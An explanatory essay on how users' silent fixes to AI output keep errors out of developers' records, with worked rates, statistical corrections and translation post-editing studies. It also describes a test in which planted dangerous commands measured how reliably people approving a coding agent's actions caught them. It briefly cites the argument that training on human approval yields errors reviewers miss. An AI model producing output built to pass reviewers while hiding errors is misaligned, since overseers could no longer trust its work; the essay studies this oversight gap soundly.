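# How silent human correction of model output hides error rates from developers

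## What silent correction is and where the error signal goes

Silent correction happens when a person fixes an AI model's output without reporting the error to the model's developer. Suppose a clerk in a housing office asks the AI assistant in her email program for a letter telling a tenant when an engineer will inspect the boiler. The visit is on 4 March, but the draft gives 14 March. She corrects the date and sends the letter. The fix takes a few seconds and the tenant gets the right date, so nobody at the office has any reason to think about it again.

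Companies that train models want to know how often those models make mistakes in real work. Part of their evidence comes from users, through ratings, complaints and telemetry (usage events that a product automatically records and sends to its maker). When the clerk corrects a wrong date, the error may not show up in any of these. If many users work as the clerk does, the model will look more accurate to its developer than to its users.

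### One wrong date in four sets of records

An assistant like the clerk's often comes from two companies. A vendor sells the software she types into, and a developer trains the model and rents the vendor access to it. Her employer keeps records too, and each of the three sees a different part of what happened.

The clerk saw the error and corrected it, but her sent folder holds only the correct letter, and in a week she may not remember that the draft was wrong.

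According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit log for Copilot, its family of AI assistants, records who used the assistant, when, in which application and with which files, along with identifiers for the prompt and the response. None of the common properties listed there describes what the user then did to the draft. Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where an organisation can search it for legal or compliance purposes. If her employer has this setup, it may hold both the draft that names 14 March and the letter that names 4 March. To find the error, someone would have to compare the two, and would first need a reason to pick that pair.

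In Dynamics 365 Customer Service, a Microsoft product for staff who deal with customers, supervisors can open a dashboard of Copilot activity. Microsoft's *Use Copilot analytics report* defines a response as "used" when someone copies text from it, and a separate figure counts the emails staff sent with content drafted using Copilot. The clerk's letter would add one to the email figure, just as a letter with no mistake in it would. The dashboard's only measure of quality is the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Microsoft (2024) also told customers that if an administrator leaves the setting for staff experience data off, Copilot still works but they will have no past interactions to analyse.

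The model's developer is furthest from the clerk's correction. The vendor's software sends her request through an API, which lets one program call another, and the model returns a draft. That exchange ends before she starts reading. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, and does not use the data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises some customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Longer storage would not help much in the clerk's case, because the log would contain a well-written letter that mentions 14 March, and nothing to show that the letter was wrong unless the prompt happened to include the correct date.

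### How it differs from missing, abandoning or complaining

A correction is silent when a user fixes an error in a model's output and no report of the error reaches the developer. A clerk who fixes an error and then complains to a colleague or tells the IT desk has still corrected it silently if neither passes the report on to the developer.

She might instead have missed the date. The letter then goes out wrong and the tenant waits at home on the wrong day, but the vendor's email count still rises by one. A count of finished tasks therefore cannot separate good checking from no checking. The delivered error rate is the share of outputs that still contain an error after the user has finished with them. To find out how many errors people miss, researchers often plant some on purpose. They know where each of these seeded errors is, so they can count how many the reviewers catch.

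She might also have abandoned the draft and written the letter herself. Some products record this as an unused response, but people discard drafts for many reasons, such as a phone call that made the letter unnecessary. Or she might have complained, which would give the developer at least a chance to learn what went wrong.

Three quantities distinguish these cases. The error rate (p) is the share of outputs that contain an error when the user receives them. The detection rate (d) is the share of those faulty outputs that the user notices and fixes, and the report rate (r) is the share of fixed errors that the user reports to the developer. Silent correction is common when d is high and r is low.

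People also change output that was correct. If the clerk replaces "Dear Ms Okafor" with "Dear Amina" because she knows the tenant, she has made a preference edit. The rate of such edits among correct outputs is q. The edit rate (e) is the share of all outputs that users change for any reason. It includes both preference edits and repairs, so it does not directly measure the error rate.

### The routes back to the developer

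Product designers divide user feedback into explicit and implicit. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of design guidance from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), describes explicit feedback as commentary that users deliberately provide on the output, such as a survey response or a rating. Implicit feedback is data about behaviour from the product's logs, such as how often people accept a recommendation. Microsoft's guideline also distinguishes the two by whether the user intends to help improve the system. The clerk gave no explicit feedback, but she gave implicit feedback if her software recorded the edit, so a silent correction can still appear in the logs.

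A feedback button is the most direct explicit way for users to report an error to developers. When a user rates a reply from Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use it for research and training, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch the button off for everyone in the organisation. The stored conversation also leaves out raw content from connected sources such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. If the engineer's schedule was in a connected file, Anthropic's staff would see a thumbs-down on a letter that looks fine. The clerk also has to press the button, and people have various reasons not to.

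Complaints carry more detail, since a person can write that the date was wrong. Google PAIR advises product teams to look for them in app-store reviews, on Twitter, in email and at call centres. But an office worker will probably complain to her own IT desk, which may not tell the vendor, and the vendor may not tell the developer. A serious and repeated fault could still reach the developer this way, but one wrong date in one letter probably will not.

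Logged edits look more promising for detecting silent correction because users don't have to do anything extra, and some vendors do collect them. Bhonsle (2024), in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*, describes how Salesforce, a business-software company, records whether a salesperson accepts a model-written sales email as it is, edits it or asks for another, and stores the details of the changes in a separate table. Oracle, another business-software vendor, explains in *How's user behavior, input, and feedback incorporated into the model?* that it records whether users accept or change the language model's output and tracks the number of changes to an automatically written response.

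Elsewhere, logging often stops at acceptance. GitHub, for example, counts an acceptance when a programmer applies a suggestion from its coding assistant, Copilot, with a built-in command or presses the Copy button. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that users accept, whatever happens to them afterwards, so a programmer who accepts ten lines and rewrites four of them still counts as having accepted the suggestion. GitHub's figure for deleted lines doesn't capture these rewrites, since it currently covers deletions by AI agents. GitHub tells managers that a high acceptance rate indicates relevant and useful suggestions. That may well be true, but a useful suggestion can still contain a bug. To track what happens after acceptance, a vendor would have to measure retention, which is how much accepted output is still in place after a stated time or at a stated step.

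Copying text into another program cuts off the error signal more completely. If the clerk pastes her draft into a word processor from a different company, the assistant's logs can't record the edits she makes there. The Dynamics dashboard counts the copy itself as use, so it records a success just when tracking of the text ends. Even when a product does record everything, the records may not reach the developer. GitHub warns that network conditions, proxy servers and settings on the user's machine can all block telemetry.

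Logged edits can also be misleading. They usually come without a reason, so a repair looks the same as an edit made out of preference. According to Bhonsle, an application may also translate the model's text or split it up before showing it, and users then give feedback on the altered version without knowing that the original was different. A user who corrects a date in that version may be fixing an error that the application introduced.

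The clerk could also have typed that the date was wrong and asked for a new draft. Such a request records the error in the conversation log, often in plain words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for implicit feedback in these logs, partly because asking users for feedback directly can disrupt their work. Telling an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, that its work is wrong or unwanted is called pushback. Developers can learn about errors from these messages only if they keep the conversations and are allowed to read them. The logs are also more likely to capture errors that are tedious to fix by hand, since a user who only has to delete the "1" from "14 March" doesn't need a new draft.

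The last route is a defect report that arrives later, when the tenant rings to ask where the engineer is or when a program crashes a month after release. Such reports can reveal only the errors that the user missed, because the ones she fixed cause no later trouble. Someone also has to trace the defect back to a model, and after a month the developer's 30-day log of the exchange may be gone.

### Contracts and companies in between

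Even a vendor that logs every edit may be unable, or not allowed, to share the record with the model's developer. Salesforce stores its feedback tables in Data Cloud, where each customer company can query its own. Oracle keeps each organisation's feedback isolated and does not further train the language model, although it considers the model's measured performance when deciding whether to upgrade. Some of the signal therefore influences which model a vendor buys, but the developer doesn't learn from it what was wrong with the old one.

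The cloud company that hosts a model can also keep prompts and outputs from the model's developer. Amazon Bedrock lets businesses use models from several developers, and AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon does not currently share prompts or outputs with them. This holds even for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which Anthropic makes available there only if the customer permits human review. Amazon keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and conducts the review itself.

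Customers want these barriers. A housing office has good reason not to share tenants' letters with a software company, and Google PAIR itself recommends letting users opt out of having their behaviour logged. But rules that protect a tenant's address also prevent the software company from seeing the corrected date.

### Translators, programmers and clerks

Much of the evidence on silent correction comes from three kinds of work, and they differ in how much of the editing anyone records.

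Translators have the fullest records of corrections because many of them correct machine output for a living. In this work, called post-editing, a person corrects a machine translation to make it fit for use. Both versions can be kept on file, sentence by sentence, so a researcher can compare them. The usual measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), which is the number of edits needed to turn the machine output into the post-edited version, divided by the number of words in the post-edited version. For example, two edits in a sentence whose final version has twenty words give an HTER of 0.1. But the files may belong to a translation agency or its client, in which case the developer of the translation system sees none of them. Like any record of edits, they also include preference edits.

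Programmers leave traces in the telemetry their editors send about suggestions and in their repositories, which store a project's code and every version that somebody commits, or saves, to its history. Both records can miss a repair made after a programmer accepts a suggestion but before the next commit. GitHub has begun to collect some of these repairs. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train models on interaction data from people on its individual Copilot plans, unless they opt out. GitHub lists outputs that users "accepted or modified" among the data it may collect. The policy excludes the Business and Enterprise plans, and therefore a large part of professional programming. GitHub also says that it will not share the data with outside model providers.

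Clerks and others who write letters, summaries and replies leave the least record of their corrections. They move text between general-purpose programs, and an ordinary letter has nothing like a commit history to show which words came from the model. Doctors and nurses who edit AI-drafted messages to patients do similar work, though a hospital's record system may keep both the draft and the sent message.

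## How corrected errors drop out of the count

Suppose that housing offices use the clerk's assistant to draft 1,000 letters. One draft in five contains an error (p = 0.20), and staff notice and fix 70% of the faulty drafts (d = 0.70). They report one fix in twenty to the developer (r = 0.05). They also change 15% of the error-free drafts (q = 0.15). These invented numbers illustrate how far the developer's figures can be from the true error rate.

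| | Staff changed it | Staff left it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft had an error | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Draft was correct | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

### Three rates from the same letters

An error enters the developer's count only if the model makes it, someone fixes it, and that person reports it. If the model makes errors in 20% of its outputs, people fix 70% of those errors, and they report 5% of the ones they fix, then the reported error rate is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.007, or 0.7%. For every 1,000 outputs, the developer receives seven reports.

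This formula assumes that people report only the errors they fix. In practice, some will also report faults they can't fix, or complain about a letter that was right. People may also notice a fault without reporting it, even when reporting is easy. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed a language model's responses, some with planted faults, and could ask for changes. When the model asked no clarifying questions, participants said they had noticed the specific fault in 50% of the faulty responses, but they named it in their request in only 38%.

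If the vendor logs edits and shares them, the developer gets a very different number. The edit rate is e = p × d + (1 − p) × q, which here is 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26. Almost half of those edits are unrelated to errors. The edit rate overstates the error rate when preference edits outnumber missed errors, and understates it when there are fewer. With these values of d and q, the edit rate equals the error rate when a third of the drafts are wrong.

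The formula also leaves out letters in which a clerk changes the greeting but misses a wrong date. If staff make preference edits to 15% of the 60 letters whose errors they missed, the edit rate rises to 26.9%, and nine letters look corrected in the log but still contain the error.

The delivered error rate, the share of letters that reach tenants with errors, is p × (1 − d), or 6%. About one untouched letter in twelve is wrong, and neither company can tell from its logs which ones. The true error rate is 20%, but the developer sees 0.7% or 26%, depending on which record it checks.

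### From the edit rate back to the error rate

A developer who knows d and q can calculate the true error rate, p, from the edit rate, e. The edit rate would equal q if every draft were correct and d if every draft were wrong. The true error rate determines where e falls between those limits, so p = (e − q)/(d − q). In the example, this recovers the error rate of 0.11/0.55 = 0.20.

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests. A test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are healthy, so the share who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published an adjustment for this in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a user's edit is treated as a positive test, the detection rate d is the test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and 1 − q is its specificity, the share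 of healthy people it clears.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

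AI researchers now use the correction when one language model grades another's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded, then adjust the grader's raw score. Like the edit rate, the raw score can be wrong in either direction. In their example, a grader that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. The clerk's edits are a less reliable test than a grader's marks, because she only wants to get a letter out, while the grader's job is to mark each answer right or wrong.

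The correction needs accurate inputs, and a developer rarely knows q. If the developer in the example observes the same 26% edit rate but assumes that q is 0.05, the estimated error rate is about 32%. Assuming 0.25 gives about 2%, and assuming 0.30 gives minus 10%, an impossible rate that shows something is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in an AI evaluation. On MovieLens, a film dataset, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled cases.

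Even good values of d and q leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of the corrected estimate is the standard error of the edit rate divided by d − q, so the margin grows as the two rates get closer. If users changed wrong and correct drafts equally often, the edit rate would contain no information about errors. In the example, with d and q known exactly, 1,000 letters give a 95% confidence interval of about five percentage points on either side of the estimated error rate. If the developer had estimated d from 100 wrong drafts and q from 100 correct ones, the interval would run from about 8% to 32%. Most of that uncertainty comes from q, because most of the drafts are correct. Similarly, the HIV survey's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, more than the estimated prevalence, largely because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

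The developer could also divide the number of reports by d × r, but that requires a good estimate of r and fails completely if no reports arrive. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar failure in an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations as failed, so its count could not be scaled up to recover the 23 distinct defects that human review confirmed in the same conversations.

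Experiments with translators have measured q, and studies of medical and office drafts have measured d, but those values may not hold for a housing office. A developer can estimate p directly, without q or d, by having experts check a random sample of outputs.

### When the edit rate falls

If d and q stay constant, the edit rate rises and falls with the error rate, so its trend is informative even though the edit rate itself is the wrong number. Suppose, however, that staff get busier or more trusting, and d drops from 0.70 to 0.40 while the model stays the same. They now fix 80 errors instead of 140, so the edit rate falls from 26% to 20% and the number of reports falls from seven to four. Every figure on the developer's dashboard improves, although twice as many tenants receive a wrong letter because the delivered error rate has risen from 6% to 12%.

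Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old detection rate makes this worse. It gives an error rate of 9%, so the developer would conclude that the model now makes fewer than half as many errors as before. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a related problem when researchers measure a grader's reliability on one model and reuse it for another. In a comparison of two models on a standard set of exam questions, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

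Reviewers can become less likely to catch errors within a single working session. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to use the company's coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the commands had not become any safer. Approving commands is quicker than editing letters and a different kind of job, so the exact figures won't carry over.

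Detection may also fall because the model improves. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research on automation complacency, which found that people monitoring a reliable system check it less as its failure rate drops. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. Unlike users of an AI assistant, the students knew the proportions in advance. Still, if users behave similarly, both d and q will change whenever p does, and values measured on one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

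An improved model could then lead to more wrong letters being delivered. If the error rate in the example dropped from 20% to 15% and the detection rate fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the delivered error rate would rise from 6% to 7.5%.

### Which errors go missing

Whether an error gets into the developer's records depends on how hard it is to spot and on who happens to be reading, so the recorded errors aren't a random sample. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a record is missing depends on the value it would have shown, even after they allow for everything they did observe. If a faulty server had instead deleted nineteen of every twenty reports at random, the seven left would be a fair sample of the 140 fixes. The developer could multiply by twenty to estimate the total and study the seven to learn what kinds of error people were fixing.

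Suppose that half of the 200 errors are easy ones, such as a misspelled name, and that staff fix 95 of those. The other half are hard, such as a notice period that is wrong for one type of tenancy, and staff fix 45. The total is still 140, so none of the overall rates change. But easy errors make up about two thirds of the fixes, while 55 of the 60 errors that reach tenants are hard ones. A developer who used the log of fixes to decide what to work on would mostly work on the kind of error that staff already catch.

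*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this pattern. The researchers deliberately changed some of the scores an AI system had given teaching videos on a five-point scale, then asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the scores. The reviewers caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. The test used only 26 planted errors in 12 videos. It also left out errors that a reviewer couldn't verify from the video, and some real errors are harder to check than the ones included.

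*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training can make the imbalance worse. Training a model on human approval rewards output that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers are unlikely to catch. The argument concerns AI-written research, which is especially hard to check, and would apply less to a date the clerk can look up.

Differences between users also distort the record. Suppose experienced staff handle half of the letters and fix 90% of the errors, while new staff handle the other half and fix 50%. If both groups make preference edits at the same rate, the experienced staff change 30% of their drafts and the new staff change 22%. The new staff send out errors in 10% of their letters, against 2% for the experienced staff, but their lower edit rate makes the assistant seem to work better for them. In *The Decision to Verify*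 (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. When it was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer, and those who trusted it more were less likely to.

A developer could adjust for these differences if the logs recorded them. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), analysts can correct for this kind of selection when they observe every factor that influences both the person's decision and the true outcome. When some of those factors are unrecorded, the bias remains. The clerk may have fixed the date because she had the engineer's schedule on her desk, and more data about her clicks would not show that.

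Ratings have the same problem, though they can make a model look worse than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, note that people tend to rate a response when it delights them or, far more often, when something has broken. In one deployed system they cite, 34% of responses were good according to the ratings, but the corrected estimate was 83%. If the housing offices sent seven thumbs-down and three thumbs-up, the failure rate would be 70% as a share of ratings but 0.7% as a share of all letters.

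Morandi and Viswanathan also tested whether statistical methods alone could correct for missing ratings. They took a public dataset with known quality scores and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often people click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down. Without those figures, similar methods were still off by 22 to 33 points. A developer estimating errors from user reports needs the same kind of information, because the reports alone don't show how many people stayed silent.

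### If the clerk fixed it, was there any harm?

If the only question is what happened to these tenants, the delivered error rate, which leaves out the 140 corrected errors, is the better measure. The clerk fixed the date, and the tenant was at home on the right day. A developer with limited staff might do better to worry about the 60 letters that went out wrong.

The office still spent time finding and fixing the errors, though. If careful reading takes 30 seconds per draft and a fix takes two minutes, the 140 fixes take less than five hours, but reading all 1,000 drafts takes more than eight, since nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Much of the time spent dealing with an unreliable model therefore goes to checking output that turns out to be fine. There is little direct evidence of how much time this checking takes. Anthropic says that business customers who let an automated check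 replace most requests for approval complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. But those customers chose the setting, and they may have been more productive to begin with.

A correction also helps only the people who are able to make it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make certain errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants could report problems with a button under every reply, were paid a small amount for using it, and could consult a textbook and search engines. They still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Participants who met the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems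 right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. The gap is large, but the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

If learners like these catch roughly 15% of errors, they would miss 170 of the 200 in the example. A statistician using the same chatbot might fix the same mistakes in seconds without reporting them. Reporting them could have warned the developer about errors that beginners would believe.

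The objection is weakest when someone is deciding whether people still need to check the output. When staff read every draft, 6% of the letters go out with errors. If a manager drops the check because there are few complaints, d becomes zero and the delivered error rate rises to 20%. Complaints were low partly because staff were correcting errors before the letters went out.

Anthropic faced this kind of decision with its coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests, which could have meant that nearly all the commands were safe or that people weren't reading them. Testers caught only 13.6% of the planted commands, which helped distinguish between the two explanations. The company then made an automated check the default for many customers. It had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but it had at least measured how much protection the human check provided.

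In Utah, a company called Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for common drugs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase, and the company has given the state analyses of cases where clinicians disagreed with the system. Before the results came in, the state had Doctronic's own data, which showed the AI matching doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months of the pilot.

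In the remaining 9% of cases, the first physician asked for more information, and a second physician usually thought the request was unnecessary, so the 9% is not an error rate. One or the other approved 97% of the renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. In the next phase, the company will check only 10% of cases. If the physicians had resolved each doubtful renewal and recorded only the final prescription, Utah would have had little more than the original 99% figure to judge whether checking so few cases was safe.

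## Experiments with translators who edit machine output

The housing-office example used invented values for the detection rate and the rate of preference edits. Translation researchers have measured both. Their usual measure, HTER, dates from 2006. Researchers can keep the original text along with the two versions of each translation, so they can check which version is right. In the housing-office example, someone who compares the clerk's draft with her letter can see that she changed 14 March to 4 March, but can't tell which date was right.

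### Two edits in nine words

HTER is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. An edit is inserting, deleting or replacing a single word, or moving a word or phrase. Moving a phrase counts as one edit, however long the phrase is.

Suppose a machine translates a letter into English and produces "The engineer will inspect on 14 March the boiler." The original gives the date as 4 March. The translator changes the sentence to "The engineer will inspect the boiler on 4 March." She has made two edits, moving "the boiler" and replacing "14" with "4". The corrected sentence has nine words, so the HTER is 2/9, or 0.22. Many studies multiply this by 100 and would report 22.

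The two edits count equally, although only the wrong date, not the clumsy word order, would have misled the tenant, who would have stayed home on the wrong day. If the translator had missed the date, the HTER would have fallen to 0.11, making the machine look twice as good.

*Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar pair of examples. One machine translation turned a warning against buying a product into advice to buy it, and a translator could fix it by adding the word "not". Another described a battery in clumsy but understandable English and needed at least five edits. A developer who used HTER to decide which fault to work on first would choose the battery translation.

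### Time, keystrokes and thought

Researchers usually divide post-editing effort into time, typing and thinking. HTER most closely reflects the typing. Correcting "14" to "4" takes a single keystroke, but the translator may first reread the original, suspect a misprint there and email the housing office to check. If the office confirms the machine's date, she leaves the sentence alone and its HTER is zero, despite the time and thought she spent on it.

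Some tools estimate thinking time from pauses. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, used a commercial editing tool that logs how long a translator spends on a segment, usually a sentence, before making the first change. This averaged 1.1 seconds per word, out of a total of 5.7. A long pause in the logs could be a hard sentence or a break. One entry came to 1,482 seconds per word, so the researchers capped thinking time at ten seconds per word. The cap would also cut off any real check that took longer.

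The same experiment shows that output needing more changes does not always take longer to edit. Fifteen professional translators worked on English texts that 13 systems had translated into Czech. They made fewer changes to the output of systems that scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. But the time they spent had no clear relationship with that score. They changed the lowest-scoring system's output most, yet spent only 5.1 seconds per word on it. They spent 8.0 seconds per word on the output of one of the three systems they changed least, longer than the 6.0 seconds they needed to translate from scratch.

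Some of this is probably due to differences between translators, since the researchers spread each system's output across several people who may work at different speeds. The systems are also five or more years old, so their ranking is out of date. Still, a developer with a record of the edits would have had a poor idea of how much work each system caused.

### Professional translations passed off as machine output

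Researchers can find out how much translators change for reasons other than machine error by giving them text that a competent person wrote. Fischer and Läubli (2020) tried this at a multinational insurance company in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* They obtained two translations of each German document, one from the company's regular outside translators and one from a machine translation system trained for the company's field. They then combined the two, taking half the segments from each.

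Ten of the insurer's translators edited the result, two working in English and four each in French and Italian. The researchers told them that the whole text was machine output and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style, and to flag wrong terminology, omissions and typographical errors. Each translator had 150 segments and 90 minutes. Three ran out of time, which left 1,267 segments to analyse.

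| German into | Human segments changed | Machine segments changed | HTER of human text | HTER of machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| French | 28% | 38% | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Italian | 27% | 20% | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in the share of segments changed were statistically significant for English and French but not for Italian. Translators changed 20% of the machine's Italian segments, but they also changed more than a quarter of those a professional had written. A developer who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that one machine segment in five was wrong. Comparing the figures for human and machine text is more informative than looking at either alone. In English, for example, translators changed about 11 more segments per hundred in the machine's output than in the professional's.

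The figures for human text don't directly measure q, the rate of preference edits, because the professionals' work contained errors. The translators flagged wrong terminology in 5% to 11% of the human segments, along with some omissions and typographical errors. Even if no segment had more than one of these faults, the flags would cover only 88 human segments, and the translators changed 152. So at least 64 of the changed segments, or 42%, had none of the three faults.

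Some of those 64 probably contained spelling or grammar mistakes, which the translators were supposed to correct but had no separate flag for. Translators probably changed others out of preference, despite being told to leave style alone. The published counts don't separate the two, but they do set an upper limit on q, which ranges from 13% to 28% depending on the language, if translators change faulty segments at least as often as correct ones.

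The design may also have affected how much the translators changed. The human and the machine used different French terms for a sole proprietorship, and one translator flagged the human's term as inconsistent after seeing the machine's. The flag was right because the machine had used the company's approved term, but mixing two sources could also create inconsistencies that neither had alone. Translators may also judge text more harshly if they think a machine wrote it. One complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a human had translated.

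There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports that people who edited both human and machine translations changed the human ones less, and suggests they may overlook errors in human text because its patterns are familiar. Rates measured on human text may therefore be a poor guide to how often people change correct machine output.

Zouhar and colleagues also slipped a human translation in among the machine ones. They measured how similar each text was to its edited version, on a scale where 1 means identical. The human translation scored 0.90 and the machine translations averaged 0.75. A second group of 17 professionals then reviewed the edited texts, with instructions to fix only true errors and ignore their own preferences. This group also received an unedited copy of the human translation and changed it about as much as the first group had, with a similarity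 of 0.87.

The researchers did the same with the raw output of one machine system. The first group's edited text had a similarity of 0.80 to that output, while the reviewers' had 0.92. Yet the reviewers rated the output's errors as more severe than average, at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with an average of 0.51. Different people did the two jobs, so the gap may partly reflect who they were. But to a developer who saw only the edits, the same output would have looked much better in the second job than in the first.

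### The same output, different editors

Some translators edit more than others even when given the same task. Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators correct the same 1,047 segments of machine-translated Spanish. Their average HTER ranged from 0.25 to 0.32, so the same output appeared to need over a quarter more correction with one translator than with another. The fastest translator spent 2.4 seconds per word, and the other four spent about 3.6 seconds or more.

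*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, all working from the same English documents. The Dutch and Italian translators left about 25% of sentences untouched on average when they corrected output from Google Translate, while the Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators left about 3%. The share also varied from one translator to another. The researchers describe the untouched sentences as "errorless", but they did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so some may have contained errors that the translator missed.

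Four of the 18 translators thought that correcting machine output was slower than translating from scratch, although the logs showed that it saved everyone time. The researchers suspect that a few very bad sentences shaped the translators' impressions more than the average sentence did. A developer who relies on users' opinions of a model could be misled in the same way.

Small changes to the software can also alter how much people edit. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professionals to correct machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Some saw plain text, and others saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed about 5% of the text and the Dutch translators 14%. With highlights, the Italians changed between 12% and 16%, and the Dutch between 9% and 11%. Most translators who saw highlights said these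 had not influenced their editing. Each group had only three people, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

*QE4PE* also planted 13 serious errors in the text, which directly measures the detection rate. The six translators who saw no highlights fixed 44% of them, while those who saw highlights fixed between 60% and 63%. All six translators without highlights removed an added phrase, and four corrected a wrong number. Three left a medical abstract reporting significant differences where the original had reported none. None of the six fixed any of the three corrupted acronyms in one document.

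The translators were professionals whose only task was to correct the text, yet they caught 44% of the planted errors, well below the 70% assumed for the housing office. However, planted errors may be harder to notice than a machine's own, especially in otherwise fluent sentences.

### When fewer edits meant more missed errors

A complete account of post-editing has to cover both whether each change was correct and whether it was necessary. A translator who replaces one good word with another has made a correct but unnecessary change. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, assessed both correctness and necessity in the work of five students who corrected machine translations from English into Finnish.

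*Correct Me If You Can* (2020) gives examples of such over-editing, in which people changed translations that were already accurate and fluent. The study also found errors that the editors left in place, including a software name that the machine had altered. Over-editing was less of a problem when the researchers asked people to mark wrong words instead of correcting them, since marking gives people less room to rewrite.

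Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted the errors that editors fixed, the errors they missed and the changes they made unnecessarily. The researchers used DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation to produce French translations of English abstracts about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sixteen NLP experts and a group of four linguists, translators and translation students or teachers then edited the output, all with the instruction to make it fit for a French-language journal.

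The linguists and translators had an average HTER of 8.0, and the experts' average was more than ten points higher. Judged by the edits alone, the machine output was much better for the linguists and translators. The researchers then classified the changes each group had made to 24 abstracts that both groups had edited.

| | NLP experts | Linguists and translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error, fixed | 255 | 194 |
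| Machine error, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine error, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text, changed to something also correct | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text, changed to something wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts fixed 72% of the machine's errors, while the linguists and translators, who had the lower HTER, fixed 54%. The linguists and translators left almost twice as many errors alone, and their finished texts contained 190 errors, compared with 131 in the experts' texts. The edit rate in the housing office similarly fell when staff stopped reading carefully, but the linguists and translators probably missed errors because they lacked specialist knowledge.

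The groups differed in how often they changed correct text, as well as in knowledge. The linguists and translators did so 75 times and the experts 132 times, which supports the researchers' suggestion that people trained in translation follow the professional guideline of making only necessary changes. These changes made up about a quarter of all edits in one group and a third in the other. Some did harm, since each group introduced about 30 new errors.

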